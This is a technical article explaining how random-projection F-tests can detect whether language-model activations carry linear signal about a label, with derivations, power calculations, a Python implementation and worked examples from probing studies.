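# Random-projection F-tests for whether model activations carry any linear signal about a behaviour or concept

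## The question a global test answers, and why the classical F-test fails at it

The projected F-test is a test of whether a large set of variables carries any linear information about an outcome. It suits data with about as many variables as observations, or more, where the ordinary F-test for a regression is weak or undefined. The table of variables is multiplied by a random matrix with few columns, and the ordinary F-test is then run on the resulting, much narrower table. Li, Kim and Wei introduced the method in *Randomized tests for high-dimensional regression* (2020) as the "sketched F-test"; sketching is computer scientists' term for compressing data with a random matrix. They wrote about regression in general, but the test is a natural candidate for research on the inner workings of neural networks, where researchers collect data with thousands of variables and a few hundred observations.

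A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector of $p$ numbers for each token. Here, an *activation* is one such vector, from one layer and one token position for one input. In large current models, $p$ is several thousand. A *probe* is a simple predictor, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations, such as "this statement is false" or "the model goes on to refuse". To train one, the researcher records one activation and one label for each of $n$ prompts, then fits the predictor. Labels are expensive and some behaviours are rare, so $n$ is often in the hundreds.

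Jalal-Kamali (2026) ran into this difficulty in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, which compares how six language models respond to awkward requests. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, was given 100 prompts that mildly conflict with the values models usually learn in training, such as a request for a message built on an unkind premise. It replied to 42 with a clarifying question and gave the other 58 a substantive answer. Jalal-Kamali wanted to know whether the model's internal state showed which kind of reply it would give before it started writing, so he recorded the activation at the last token before the reply, at every fourth layer. For each layer, $n = 100$ and $p = 8{,}192$.

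With those dimensions, a probe fits its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal, so training accuracy can't be used to detect signal. Fitting a linear probe to 100 labels means solving 100 equations in 8,192 unknowns, and there are infinitely many exact solutions as long as no activation vector is a linear combination of the others. This is true even if the labels were assigned by tossing a coin.

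Jalal-Kamali avoided this by scoring the probe (a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights) only on prompts it had not trained on, using five-fold cross-validation with a nested cross-validation to choose the penalty. The study then shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer to find the scores it produces when the labels are random. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes so that guessing scores 0.5, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, with a peak of 0.866. Every layer from 4 onward scored higher than its shuffled distribution by the study's criterion, and from layer 16 onward the real labels scored higher than all 200 shuffles. Layer 0 was not among these layers, so a score of 0.63 on 100 prompts was apparently too low to distinguish from chance.

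### Presence, readability and use

People put three rather different questions to data like these, and it helps to keep them apart.

The most modest question is whether the activations carry any linear signal about the label. This is a yes-or-no question about the population that the prompts came from, and it is the only one that a global test addresses. A researcher may also want to know how well a probe can read the signal. Measures of this, such as held-out accuracy, depend on how much data the probe was trained on as well as on the activations. A third question is whether the model uses the signal when it produces the behaviour, which requires an intervention to answer because recording activations can't settle it.

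Jalal-Kamali tested all three. The shuffled labels tested presence, and the 0.866 measured readability. To test use, the study subtracted the average layer-40 activation of the other prompts from that of the clarifying-question prompts, and added multiples of the resulting direction to the model's activations while it wrote. On 50 test prompts, the rate of clarifying questions rose from 0% at the largest negative multiple to 40% with nothing added and 86% at the largest positive multiple. Removing the direction from every layer cut the count from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data were swapped. Removing a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23.

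The answers can differ. The study also trained an identically configured probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had produced none of these replies, and this probe reached 0.72. Jalal-Kamali's explanation is that the prompts that draw a clarifying question are more ambiguous, and any competent model represents ambiguity. So the small model's activations very probably carry a linear signal about the label. A global test with enough power would correctly reject "no signal" there, but the rejection would be no evidence about the mechanism in the large model.

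*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing any interpretability finding against the null hypothesis that it arose from random computation. Its suggested comparisons include randomising the network's weights, using a partly trained checkpoint, and shuffling the labels. These test different things. A network with random weights still computes something from the prompt, so its activations may well predict the label. Shuffling the labels or running an F-test can show that activations and label are associated, but a separate comparison is needed to tell whether training contributed to that association.

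The modest question is still worth asking, mostly because a disappointing probe result is ambiguous. A held-out accuracy of 0.55 may mean that the activations contain no signal, or that they contain one the probe can't learn from a few hundred examples. Detecting that a direction exists takes less data than identifying it, so a test built for detection can in principle succeed where the probe fails.

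As of December 2026, no probing study appears to have used the projected F-test to test for linear signal. Studies that do test for signal shuffle the labels instead. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data, recomputes its probe statistic on permuted labels, and its shortcut for linear probes runs 1,000 permutations in seconds on a laptop. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses shuffling as a sanity check on probes for whether a model answers medical questions correctly. It measures the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC was 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled labels, but the highest shuffled value was 0.622, so a single score in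 the low 0.6s is weak evidence of signal.

### The linear model and the global null

The F-test starts from the linear model

$$y = X\beta + \text{noise}.$$

Here $y$ is the list of $n$ labels, $X$ is the $n \times p$ table with one activation per row, $\beta$ is an unknown vector of $p$ weights, and the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. In practice one also includes an intercept or, equivalently, subtracts the mean from the labels and from each column of $X$. The *global null* is the hypothesis $\beta = 0$, meaning that no linear combination of the activation coordinates predicts the label. The alternative is $\beta \neq 0$, with no restriction on the direction of $\beta$ or on how many of its coordinates are nonzero.

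A yes/no label coded as 1 and 0 does not follow this model exactly, since its noise can take only two values at any activation. Steinberger (2016), in *The relative effects of dimensionality and multiplicity of hypotheses on the F-test*, points out that when the linear model is wrong, one can still define $\beta$ as the weights of the best linear predictor, the one with the smallest expected squared error, and ask whether those weights are zero. For a two-class label, this null means that the two classes have the same average activation. The test therefore cannot detect relationships that leave these averages equal. For example, if the classes differ only in spread, or if the label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign, the global null can be true even though the activations determine the label completely.

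Two error rates describe any such test. Its *level* is the probability of rejecting when there is no signal, which convention sets at 5%. Its *power* is the probability of rejecting when there is one, and power depends on how strong the signal is. The natural measure of *signal strength* is the variance of the label that the activations explain linearly, divided by the variance they leave unexplained:

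$$s = \frac{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}{\sigma^2} = \frac{R^2}{1-R^2},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $R^2$ is the explained share of the label's variance in the population. If the activations explain a fifth of the variance, $s = 0.25$.

### The F-statistic and what it costs to have many coordinates

Fit the regression by least squares and compute the sample version of $R^2$. The F-statistic is then

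$$F = \frac{R^2/p}{(1-R^2)/(n-p-1)}.$$

The numerator is the explained variation per coordinate, and the denominator is the leftover variation per remaining degree of freedom, which estimates the noise variance. Li and colleagues write the same statistic in terms of the estimated weights and omit the intercept, so they have $n-p$ where the formula above has $n-p-1$. When $\beta = 0$ and the noise is normal, $F$ follows the F-distribution with $p$ and $n-p-1$ degrees of freedom, whatever the distribution of the activations. The test rejects $\beta = 0$ when $F$ exceeds the upper 5% point of that distribution.

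The F-statistic divides by degrees of freedom because least squares explains some of the variance in the label even when there is no signal. With normal noise and no signal, the sample $R^2$ averages $p/(n-1)$. For 400 prompts, 40 useless coordinates explain about 10% of the variance, 360 explain about 90%, and 399 explain all of it. The F-statistic corrects for this inflation, so the test's level stays at 5% as $p$ grows, but its power falls.

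How much goes? Li and colleagues give a large-sample formula for normal activations and normal noise, in the regime where $p/n$ settles at some value between 0 and 1 as $n$ grows:

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(-z_\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{(1-p/n)\,n}{2p/n}}\; s\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and $z_\alpha$ is its upper $\alpha$ point, 1.645 for a 5% test. The derivation assumes that $s$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. This is standard because any sensible test eventually detects a signal of fixed size, so researchers compare tests using signals near the limit of what they can detect.

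With $n = 400$, 80% power at the 5% level requires the expression inside $\Phi$ to equal 0.84, so the square root times $s$ must be about 2.49. When $p = 40$, the square root is 42.4 and $s$ must be about 0.06. When $p = 360$, the square root is 4.7 and $s$ must be about 0.53, nine times as large.

One can see where the nine comes from by solving the formula for $s$:

$$s \approx 2.49\,\frac{\sqrt{2p}}{n\sqrt{1-p/n}}.$$

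Going from 40 coordinates to 360 triples $\sqrt{p}$. This part of the loss comes from not knowing which direction carries the signal, because the numerator of $F$ averages over $p$ directions, all but one of which may be pure noise. The factor $\sqrt{1-p/n}$ also shrinks by a factor of three, from 0.95 to 0.32. This part comes from the denominator, where the noise estimate now has 39 degrees of freedom instead of 359. For example, a signal of $s = 0.1$ raises the expected numerator, measured in units of the noise variance, from 1 to about 2.0 when $p = 40$, but only to about 1.11 when $p = 360$. The thresholds for rejection are near 1.4 and 1.5, so the expected numerator is well above the threshold in the first case and well below it in the second.

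The formula somewhat overstates the test's power, though. Steinberger proved a more general version and checked it by simulation, using 100 observations, 60 coordinates and 10,000 simulated data sets for each signal strength. The normal approximation was accurate only close to the null. A different approximation, the non-central F-distribution with non-centrality $s(n-1)$, stayed close to the simulated power over the whole range, and replacing normal noise and regressors with heavier-tailed noise and skewed regressors made almost no difference. For $n = 400$, that approximation puts the signal needed for 80% power at about 0.074 rather than 0.06 when $p = 40$, and at about 0.76 rather than 0.53 when $p = 360$. The simple formula is good enough for seeing general trends, but a researcher planning a study should use the non-central F, which is available in any statistics package.

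The F-test is undefined once $p$ reaches $n$ (or $n-1$, if the regression has an intercept). The regression then reproduces the labels exactly, so $R^2$ is 1 and the denominator of $F$ is zero divided by a number of degrees of freedom that is itself zero or negative. Least squares has to invert $X^\top X$, which is singular when $X$ has more columns than rows. Li and colleagues trace the test's weakness when $p$ is just below $n$ to the same inversion. The sample covariance matrix is still invertible there, but its inverse is a highly variable estimate of $\Sigma^{-1}$.

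### Signal strength for a yes/no label

Most people who work with probes think about how well a probe separates two classes, not about $s$. For a two-class label, $s$ can be converted exactly into a measure of that separation.

Let $\pi$ be the share of positive examples, let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and suppose the classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_w$ around their own means. The Mahalanobis distance $D$ between the class means is given by $D^2 = \delta^\top \Sigma_w^{-1}\delta$. It is the distance between the means in units of the within-class standard deviation, along the direction that separates the classes best. Now regress the 0/1 label on the activations. The label has variance $\pi(1-\pi)$, its covariance with the activations is $\pi(1-\pi)\delta$, and the overall covariance matrix of the activations is $\Sigma_w +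 \pi(1-\pi)\delta\delta^\top$. Putting these into the definition of $R^2$ gives

$$R^2 = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)D^2}{1+\pi(1-\pi)D^2}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad s = \pi(1-\pi)D^2.$$

If the classes are also normal, the best linear probe has an AUC of $\Phi(D/\sqrt{2})$, which does not depend on $\pi$. The table lists this AUC for a few distances.

| $D$ | AUC of the best linear probe | $s$, balanced classes | $s$, 10% positives |
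|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The last column shows that signal strength also depends on how rare the behaviour is. If two data sets have the same geometry and the same achievable AUC, but one is balanced and the other has 10% positives, the second has little more than a third of the first's signal strength, because most of its prompts come from one class and add little information about how the classes differ. AUC alone therefore doesn't predict how well the test will do.

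With balanced classes and $n = 400$, the non-central F figures imply that 80% power requires a best achievable AUC of about 0.65 when $p = 40$ and about 0.89 when $p = 360$. Most people would call a signal with $D = 1$ a decent probe result. The classical test detects it almost every time when $p = 40$, but between a quarter and a third of the time when $p = 360$.

These are AUCs for the best possible linear probe, trained on unlimited data. A probe trained on a few hundred prompts does worse, so its measured score tends to understate $D$. If the classes are normally distributed, the balanced accuracy of 0.866 in Jalal-Kamali's study corresponds to $D$ of about 2.2 and $s$ of about 1.2. The true values at that layer may be higher (or a little lower, since 0.866 is the best of many layers). A signal that strong hardly needs a sensitive test. The 0.63 at layer 0 corresponds to $s$ of about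 0.11, and the choice of test matters for signals of that size.

### The same test under another name

For a two-class label the F-test is a much older acquaintance of statisticians, Hotelling's two-sample $T^2$ test. The $T^2$ statistic measures the distance between two group means by plugging sample estimates into $D^2$ and scaling by the group sizes. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, write it in a form that makes the link plain. In the notation used above, with $R^2$ from regressing the label on the activations,

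$$T^2 = (n-2)\,\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}.$$

$T^2$ and $F$ are thus increasing functions of the same number, so the two tests always give the same p-value. The power formulas match as well. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright, 2011) applied random projection to Hotelling's test nine years before the regression version. Its power formula has $b(1-b)D^2$ where the regression formula has $s$. Here $b$ is one group's share, and $D$ is measured after projection.

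This is useful because the two-sample literature addressed the dimension problem first. Lopes and colleagues had in mind gene-expression studies, which measure hundreds or thousands of genes in perhaps a few dozen patients per group. They credit Bai and Saranadasa with showing that Hotelling's test loses its power as $p$ approaches $n$. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) attributes the loss to the number of free entries in the covariance matrix, which is $p(p+1)/2$ for $p$ variables. With 360 coordinates, the test has to estimate 64,980 entries from 400 prompts. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) adds that at moderate dimension there is little to gain from using another test, since Hotelling's test is optimal for a difference between normal means, and a test based on classification accuracy usually has less power.

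The two-sample view also removes the need to assume normal noise in the label, which a yes/no label can't have. Hotelling's version treats the labels as fixed, and its F-distribution is exact if the activations are normal within each class, with the same covariance in both. Whether real activations are close enough to that is an empirical question.

Deriving the labels from the activations themselves invalidates the test. Chen and Gao study what happens when an analyst clusters the data and then tests whether two of the clusters have different means. In their simulations, the ordinary Hotelling test rejected a true null in 85% to 100% of runs. This happens because clustering picks groups whose means differ, while the F-distribution describes groups fixed beforehand. A probing study that finds "two modes" in activation space and then tests whether they differ has the same problem. Taking the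 labels from the prompts, or from judges who read the model's replies, avoids it.

### A running example

Suppose a researcher has 400 prompts, 200 with the label and 200 without, and an activation with 4,096 coordinates for each prompt. The label is balanced, so $s = D^2/4$, and a signal that would let an ideal linear probe reach an AUC of 0.76 has $s = 0.25$. The classical F-test cannot be used here because there are about ten times as many coordinates as prompts.

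If the researcher kept only 40 of the coordinates, the F-test could be computed and would have 80% power against any signal with $s$ of about 0.074 or more *in those 40 coordinates*. But nobody knows beforehand which coordinates to keep, and the test would miss a signal that sits in the other 4,056. The projected F-test instead keeps 40 random mixtures of all 4,096 coordinates, so no coordinate drops out entirely. Some of the signal is still lost in the mixing, but a signal that starts at $s = 0.25$ can lose about 70% of its strength and the F-test will still detect it 80% of the time.

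## Running the projected F-test step by step

The researcher with 400 prompts and 4,096 coordinates first picks $k$, the number of random mixtures to keep. Any $k$ up to $n-2$ gives a valid test, though some values give far more power than others, and the calculations below use $k = 80$. The procedure of Li and colleagues, with an intercept added, then goes like this:

1. Draw a $p \times k$ matrix $S$ of independent standard normal numbers, without consulting the labels.
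2. Compute $XS$. Each row now holds $k$ random mixtures of one prompt's $p$ coordinates.
3. Regress the labels on $XS$ by least squares, with an intercept, and note the $R^2$.
4. Compute
$$F = \frac{R^2/k}{(1-R^2)/(n-k-1)}.$$
5. Reject $\beta = 0$ if $F$ exceeds the upper 5% point of the F-distribution with $k$ and $n-k-1$ degrees of freedom.

*High-Dimensional Tests Based on Random Projection Approach* (Liu, 2021) likewise includes an intercept, by centring the columns of $X$. The intercept uses one degree of freedom, which hardly matters, but omitting it can invalidate the test. Balanced 0/1 labels average 0.5, and if the average activation is far from zero, some combination of the 80 mixtures will be nearly constant across prompts. Without an intercept, the regression uses that combination to fit the 0.5. $F$ can then average about 6 when there is no signal, and the test rejects practically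 every time.

In Python the whole test takes a few lines. The optional table `Z` holds variables to adjust for, such as prompt length.

```
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import f

def projected_f_test(X, y, k, Z=None, seed=0):
    n, p = X.shape
    S = np.random.default_rng(seed).standard_normal((p, k))
    null = np.ones((n, 1)) if Z is None else np.column_stack([np.ones(n), Z])
    full = np.column_stack([null, X @ S])
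    def rss(A):
        return np.sum((y - A @ np.linalg.lstsq(A, y, rcond=None)[0]) ** 2)
    df = n - full.shape[1]
    F = ((rss(null) - rss(full)) / k) / (rss(full) / df)
    return F, f.sf(F, k, df)
```

Nearly all the computation is in the product $XS$, which takes $O(npk)$ operations. The regression adds $O(nk^2)$, which is less because $k$ is smaller than $p$. In the example, $npk$ is about 131 million, which takes a fraction of a second on a laptop and is far less computation than running a language model on 400 prompts. For larger problems, Liu suggests a sparse $S$, in which each entry is zero with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{p}$ and otherwise $\pm p^{1/4}$ with equal probability. With 4,096 coordinates, 63 of every 64 entries are zero on average.

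### A worked calculation

Suppose the regression on 80 mixtures gives $R^2 = 0.27$. Then

$$F = \frac{0.27/80}{0.73/319} \approx 1.47.$$

On average, 80 useless columns explain $80/399$ of the variance, or about 0.20, so the evidence for a signal is the 0.07 by which the $R^2$ of 0.27 exceeds that baseline. The 5% critical value of the F-distribution with 80 and 319 degrees of freedom is 1.32, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.249. The test therefore rejects the null hypothesis, with a p-value of 0.010.

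The adjusted $R^2$, which corrects for the number of columns, is 0.087. This is a fair estimate of the share of the label's variance that these 80 mixtures explain in the population. It tends to understate the share that all 4,096 coordinates explain, because the projection discards some signal.

Liu's rejection rule treats $(F-1)/\sqrt{2/(n\rho(1-\rho))}$, where $\rho = k/n$, as a standard normal variable instead of using the F-distribution. In this example it gives a p-value of 0.0036, about a third of the exact one, and a critical value of 1.29. With normal noise, rejecting when $F$ exceeds 1.29 gives a false-positive rate of about 6.5% rather than 5%. The approximation improves as $n$ and $k$ grow, but it is unnecessary because statistics packages include the F-distribution.

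### Why the level is exact

The 5% level holds exactly, for any number of coordinates, if the noise in the labels is normal with constant variance and independent of the activations.

Under the null, $y = \alpha \mathbf{1} + \sigma z$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, $\alpha$ is the intercept and $z$ is a vector of $n$ independent standard normal numbers. Let $C = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/n$, the matrix that subtracts the mean from a vector, and let $H$ be the matrix that projects onto the column space of $CXS$. The regression splits the centred labels into a fitted part $Hy$ and a residual part $(C-H)y$. Both $H$ and $C - H$ send a constant vector to zero, so $\alpha$ drops out. The noise level $\sigma$ appears in both parts and cancels from the ratio, leaving

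$$F = \frac{z^\top H z/k}{z^\top (C-H) z/(n-k-1)}.$$

With $X$ and $S$ held fixed, $H$ projects onto a subspace of dimension $k$, and $C-H$ projects onto a perpendicular subspace of dimension $n-k-1$. A standard normal vector has the same spread in every direction, so the squared length of its projection onto a $k$-dimensional subspace follows the chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, and its projections onto perpendicular subspaces are independent. $F$ is therefore a ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom, which is the definition of the F-distribution. This distribution is the same for every $X$ and $S$, so it also holds when both are random.

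This argument does not depend on the number of coordinates $p$ or the distribution of the activations. The only requirements on $S$ are that it is drawn without using the labels and that the $k$ columns of $CXS$ are linearly independent. Normal entries guarantee linear independence as long as the centred activations have rank at least $k$.

Li and colleagues checked their test's level by simulation with 50 observations and 500 coordinates. Across six settings with no signal, the test rejected in 3.0% to 5.4% of 500 runs. Chance alone moves such an estimate by about one percentage point either way. Three of these settings built the regressors from a heavy-tailed t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance, and the rejection rates there were 3.0%, 4.0% and 4.6%.

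Most probing studies violate the F-test's assumption of normal noise, because the noise in a yes/no label can't be normal. This matters to the extent that it makes the test miscalibrated, and permuting the labels is one way to deal with it.

### What one may do to the activations first

The proof holds for any fixed $X$, so it also holds for any table computed from $X$ alone. A researcher can centre the coordinates, rescale them to equal variance, drop those that barely vary, or remove the leading principal components without changing the test's 5% level.

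These steps can change the power, however. In the classical F-test, rescaling a coordinate makes no difference because the regression weight adjusts to compensate, but the projected test rescales before mixing. Each mixture adds up all the coordinates with random weights of similar size, so a few coordinates with very large variance can dominate all 80 mixtures. Rescaling to equal variance prevents this. It helps if the signal is mostly in low-variance coordinates and hurts if it is in high-variance ones, and the researcher has to choose whether to rescale without trying both options on the labels.

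Preparation that uses labels and activations together makes the test invalid. For example, someone might keep the 80 coordinates with the largest difference between the two classes instead of taking random mixtures. Even if all 4,096 coordinates are independent of each other and of the label, these 80 will give an $R^2$ of roughly 0.65, well above the critical value of 0.249, because they are the 2% that differ most between the classes by chance. Projecting the selected coordinates afterwards doesn't fix this, since the selection has already made $X$ depend on the noise in $y$.

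A researcher who draws 20 matrices $S$ and reports only the smallest p-value has a false-positive rate of up to 64% if the 20 results are independent. There are legitimate ways to combine several draws. Trying several values of $k$ or several ways of rescaling, and keeping the one that rejects, is the same mistake. It is good practice to fix the seed, $k$ and the preparation before loading the labels.

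Choices that depend only on the labels do not invalidate the test. If a researcher has 2,000 prompts and picks 200 of each class at random to balance the data, the activations and labels remain unrelated under the null. A choice that depends on both activations and labels is also valid if it is made on separate prompts. For example, a researcher can select coordinates on half of the data and test on the other half, because the selection is fixed before the second half is used.

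### Adjusting for prompt length and other nuisance variables

A rejection may have a dull explanation. If false statements in the data set tend to be longer than true ones, and the activations encode length, then the activations predict the label through length. The remedy is to compare two regressions. The null regression predicts the label from an intercept and $q$ nuisance variables, and the full regression adds the $k$ random mixtures. With $\mathrm{RSS}_0$ and $\mathrm{RSS}_1$ for their residual sums of squares,

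$$F = \frac{(\mathrm{RSS}_0 - \mathrm{RSS}_1)/k}{\mathrm{RSS}_1/(n-q-k-1)},$$

and the reference distribution has $k$ and $n-q-k-1$ degrees of freedom. The null hypothesis is now that the activations add no linear information about the label beyond what the nuisance variables provide. The exactness proof carries over once $C$ removes the nuisance variables as well as the mean.

This can change the test's result. Suppose prompt length and the 80 mixtures together give the same $R^2$ of 0.27 as before, but length alone accounts for 0.05. The mixtures then add only 0.22, so $F$ falls to about 1.20 and the p-value rises from 0.010 to 0.14.

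The nuisance variables belong in both regressions. Regressing only the labels on length and running the ordinary test on the residuals leaves length in the activations, so the ratio no longer follows the F-distribution exactly. Removing length from both the labels and the mixtures gives the correct $F$, provided one also subtracts the $q$ degrees of freedom. These adjustments are all linear, so if the label depends nonlinearly on length, the regressions also need the square of length or a set of length bins.

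In Liu's derivation, only the part of the activations that the nuisance variables fail to predict contributes to the power of the adjusted test. The covariance matrix of that part is $\Sigma_{22} - \Sigma_{21}\Sigma_{11}^{-1}\Sigma_{12}$, where $\Sigma_{11}$ is the covariance matrix of the nuisance variables, $\Sigma_{22}$ is that of the activations, and $\Sigma_{12}$ and $\Sigma_{21}$ hold the covariances between the two. Adjusting for a variable that closely tracks the concept of interest will therefore remove most of the signal along with the confounding.

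Projecting the nuisance variables as well, for instance when they include the count of every word in the vocabulary, changes what the F-test guarantees. *Projection-Based Partial Correlation Inference Beyond Sparsity* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the association between two variables after adjusting for many others through a projection. It shows that the F-test is exact for the hypothesis that the association is zero given the *projected* nuisance variables. This is in general different from the hypothesis the researcher cares about, which concerns the original nuisance variables, because the test does not adjust for whatever the projection discards, and that can still produce a rejection. Lin, Zhou and colleagues instead learn a suitable projection from a separate training sample, but even then the test of the original hypothesis is valid only in large samples and under conditions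 on the covariance structure. For a probing study, it is simpler to use few nuisance variables and leave them unprojected.

### How much signal the projection lets through

If $\beta \neq 0$ and the activations vary in every direction, a random projection almost never removes the signal completely. But it can leave very little of the signal, and the power of the test depends on how much is left.

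Consider the best linear prediction of the label from the $k$ mixtures, given unlimited data. Its weights are $(S^\top\Sigma S)^{-1}S^\top\Sigma\beta$, and the variance it explains is

$$\Delta_k^2 = \beta^\top\Sigma S\,(S^\top\Sigma S)^{-1}S^\top\Sigma\beta.$$

This is the *retained signal*. The vector $\Sigma^{1/2}\beta$ has squared length $\beta^\top\Sigma\beta$, the full explained variance, and $\Delta_k^2$ is the squared length of its orthogonal projection onto the $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of $\Sigma^{1/2}S$. Orthogonal projection can't lengthen a vector, so $\Delta_k^2 \le \beta^\top\Sigma\beta$.

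The signal that the projection loses turns into noise. The label still varies with those parts of the activation, but the regression can no longer see them, so their contribution ends up in the residual. Li and colleagues write the new noise variance as

$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2 + \beta^\top\Sigma\beta - \Delta_k^2.$$

If the activations are normally distributed, the extra noise is also normal and independent of the mixtures, so the projected data follow an ordinary linear model with signal strength $\Delta_k^2/\nu^2$.

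In the running example, the balanced label has variance 0.25. A signal strength of $s = 0.25$ means that the activations explain 0.05 of this variance and leave 0.20 unexplained. If the projection retains half the explained variance, then $\Delta_k^2 = 0.025$ and $\nu^2 = 0.225$. The signal strength after projection is 0.111, slightly less than half its original value.

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ determines how much of the signal the projection keeps. If $\Sigma$ has rank $k$ or less, the activations vary in at most $k$ directions, and the projection loses nothing because $k$ random mixtures of $k$ quantities determine all of them. If the activations vary equally in every direction, the subspace is completely random and keeps a share $k/p$ of the signal on average. With 80 mixtures of 4,096 coordinates, that share is 2%, which leaves a signal strength of about 0.004. The test would then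 reject about 6% of the time, barely more often than if there were no signal.

Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues turns the retained signal into power. It assumes that the activations and the noise are normal, that $k/n$ approaches some value between 0 and 1, and that the signal $\beta^\top\Sigma\beta$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Then for almost every sequence of projections,

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta_k^2}{\sigma^2}\sqrt{\frac{n(n-k)}{2k}} - z_\alpha\right).$$

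This is the power formula for the classical F-test, slightly rearranged, with $k$ in place of $p$ and the retained signal in place of the full signal. The denominator is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\nu^2$ because the signal, including the part lost in projection, shrinks to zero in the limit. The proof mostly consists of checking that the projected data satisfy the conditions of the classical result. An appendix replaces normality with conditions on tails and moments.

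That simplification overstates power at realistic signal sizes. For the example with half the signal retained, the formula gives a power of 97%. Liu's version keeps the enlarged noise variance in the denominator, which lowers the power to 93%. *Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean* (Ouyang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also drops the assumption that the signal is vanishingly small relative to the noise. Its formula divides the expression inside $\Phi$ by a factor that grows with the signal, because a stronger signal also makes $F$ more variable, and gives about 84%. The non-central F-distribution with non-centrality $(n-1)\Delta_k^2/\nu^2$ gives 82%, which is the figure to use when planning a study. To reach 80% power with $k = 80$, a signal needs a strength of about 0.107 *after* projection.

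Ouyang and colleagues also point out that the projected test can fail to detect the shrinking signals that these theorems consider. This happens when all eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ stay within fixed bounds, so that no direction is much more variable than another, and $n$ grows no faster than $p^{2/3}$. The power then falls to the level of the test, so the test rejects only 5% of the time, as it would with no signal. Theorem 1 remains true, since it only expresses power in terms of $\Delta_k^2$, but whether $\Delta_k^2$ is large enough to be useful depends on the data.

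### Where the test came from

Lopes and colleagues' 2011 two-sample test follows the same steps, but uses Hotelling's test instead of the regression. Its degrees of freedom match those above, so with 200 samples in each group and 80 projections, they are 80 and 319. Lopes and colleagues also introduced the original $\Delta_k^2$, which they defined as the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two group means after projection.

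Lopes and colleagues wanted their test to keep information about correlations. The leading tests of the time handled a singular covariance matrix by replacing it with the identity matrix or its own diagonal, which treats the variables as uncorrelated. The projected test instead uses the $k \times k$ covariance matrix of the mixtures, which still reflects how the original variables move together. Lopes and colleagues also expected projection to help meet Hotelling's requirement that the data be normal within each group, since random mixtures of many variables tend to look normal even when the variables themselves don't. This helps in probing because the test assumes normality for 80 sums of coordinates rather than for thousands of individual coordinates.

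Li and colleagues extended the idea to regression in 2020. Their version accepts any numerical label, such as a 1-to-10 rating of how evasive a reply is, and its significance level is exact whatever the distribution of the activations. They also based the choice of $k$ on the covariance spectrum, whereas Lopes and colleagues had recommended setting it to half the sample size.

A group at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University developed the same regression test in parallel. It appears in Liu's thesis of July 2021 and in a journal article by Liu, Zhao and Huang (2023), *New Tests for High-Dimensional Linear Regression Based on Random Projection*. Their main addition is the test with nuisance variables. The thesis also proves that the null distribution is approximately right in large samples when the noise isn't normal, provided its fourth moment is finite, including when $p$ is far larger than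 $n$. A later chapter extends the test to single-index models, which include logistic regression, so the test can also handle yes/no labels.

Researchers with two-class labels can use existing R software. Ortiz's *RandomProjectionTest* (2024) runs the test of Lopes and colleagues for one or two samples. The SHT package has another implementation, which can also compute the p-value by random permutation, according to R Documentation's *Two-sample Test for Multivariate Means by Lopes, Jacob, and Wainwright (2011)*. If the label is numerical or there is a nuisance variable, researchers need the regression version, which they can run with any least-squares routine after computing $XS$.

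## Choosing how many projections to keep

The projected F-test has the right level for every $k$ up to $n-2$, so the choice of $k$ affects only its power. A larger $k$ retains more of the signal. However, it also dilutes that signal, because the numerator of $F$ averages it over all $k$ directions, and it leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the noise.

### What a larger k costs

Setting the power in Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues to 80% and solving for the signal gives the strength that must be left after projection:

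$$\frac{\Delta_k^2}{\sigma^2} \approx 2.49\,\sqrt{\frac{2k}{n(n-k)}}.$$

The table gives this value for several choices of $k$, next to the more accurate value from the non-central F-distribution. Each AUC is the highest a linear probe could reach on the $k$ mixtures when the classes are balanced.

| $n$ | $k$ | Signal needed, Theorem 1 | AUC | Signal needed, non-central F | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
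| 400 | 200 | 0.176 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 80 | 0.088 | 0.66 | 0.107 | 0.68 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.040 | 0.61 | 0.055 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.352 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.176 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.081 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

With 400 prompts, going from 20 projections to 200 raises the required signal about fourfold, so the increase is worthwhile only if the larger set retains about four times as much signal. While the number of projections $k$ is small compared with the number of prompts $n$, the required signal grows like $\sqrt{k}$, so doubling $k$ helps if the retained signal rises by more than about 41%.

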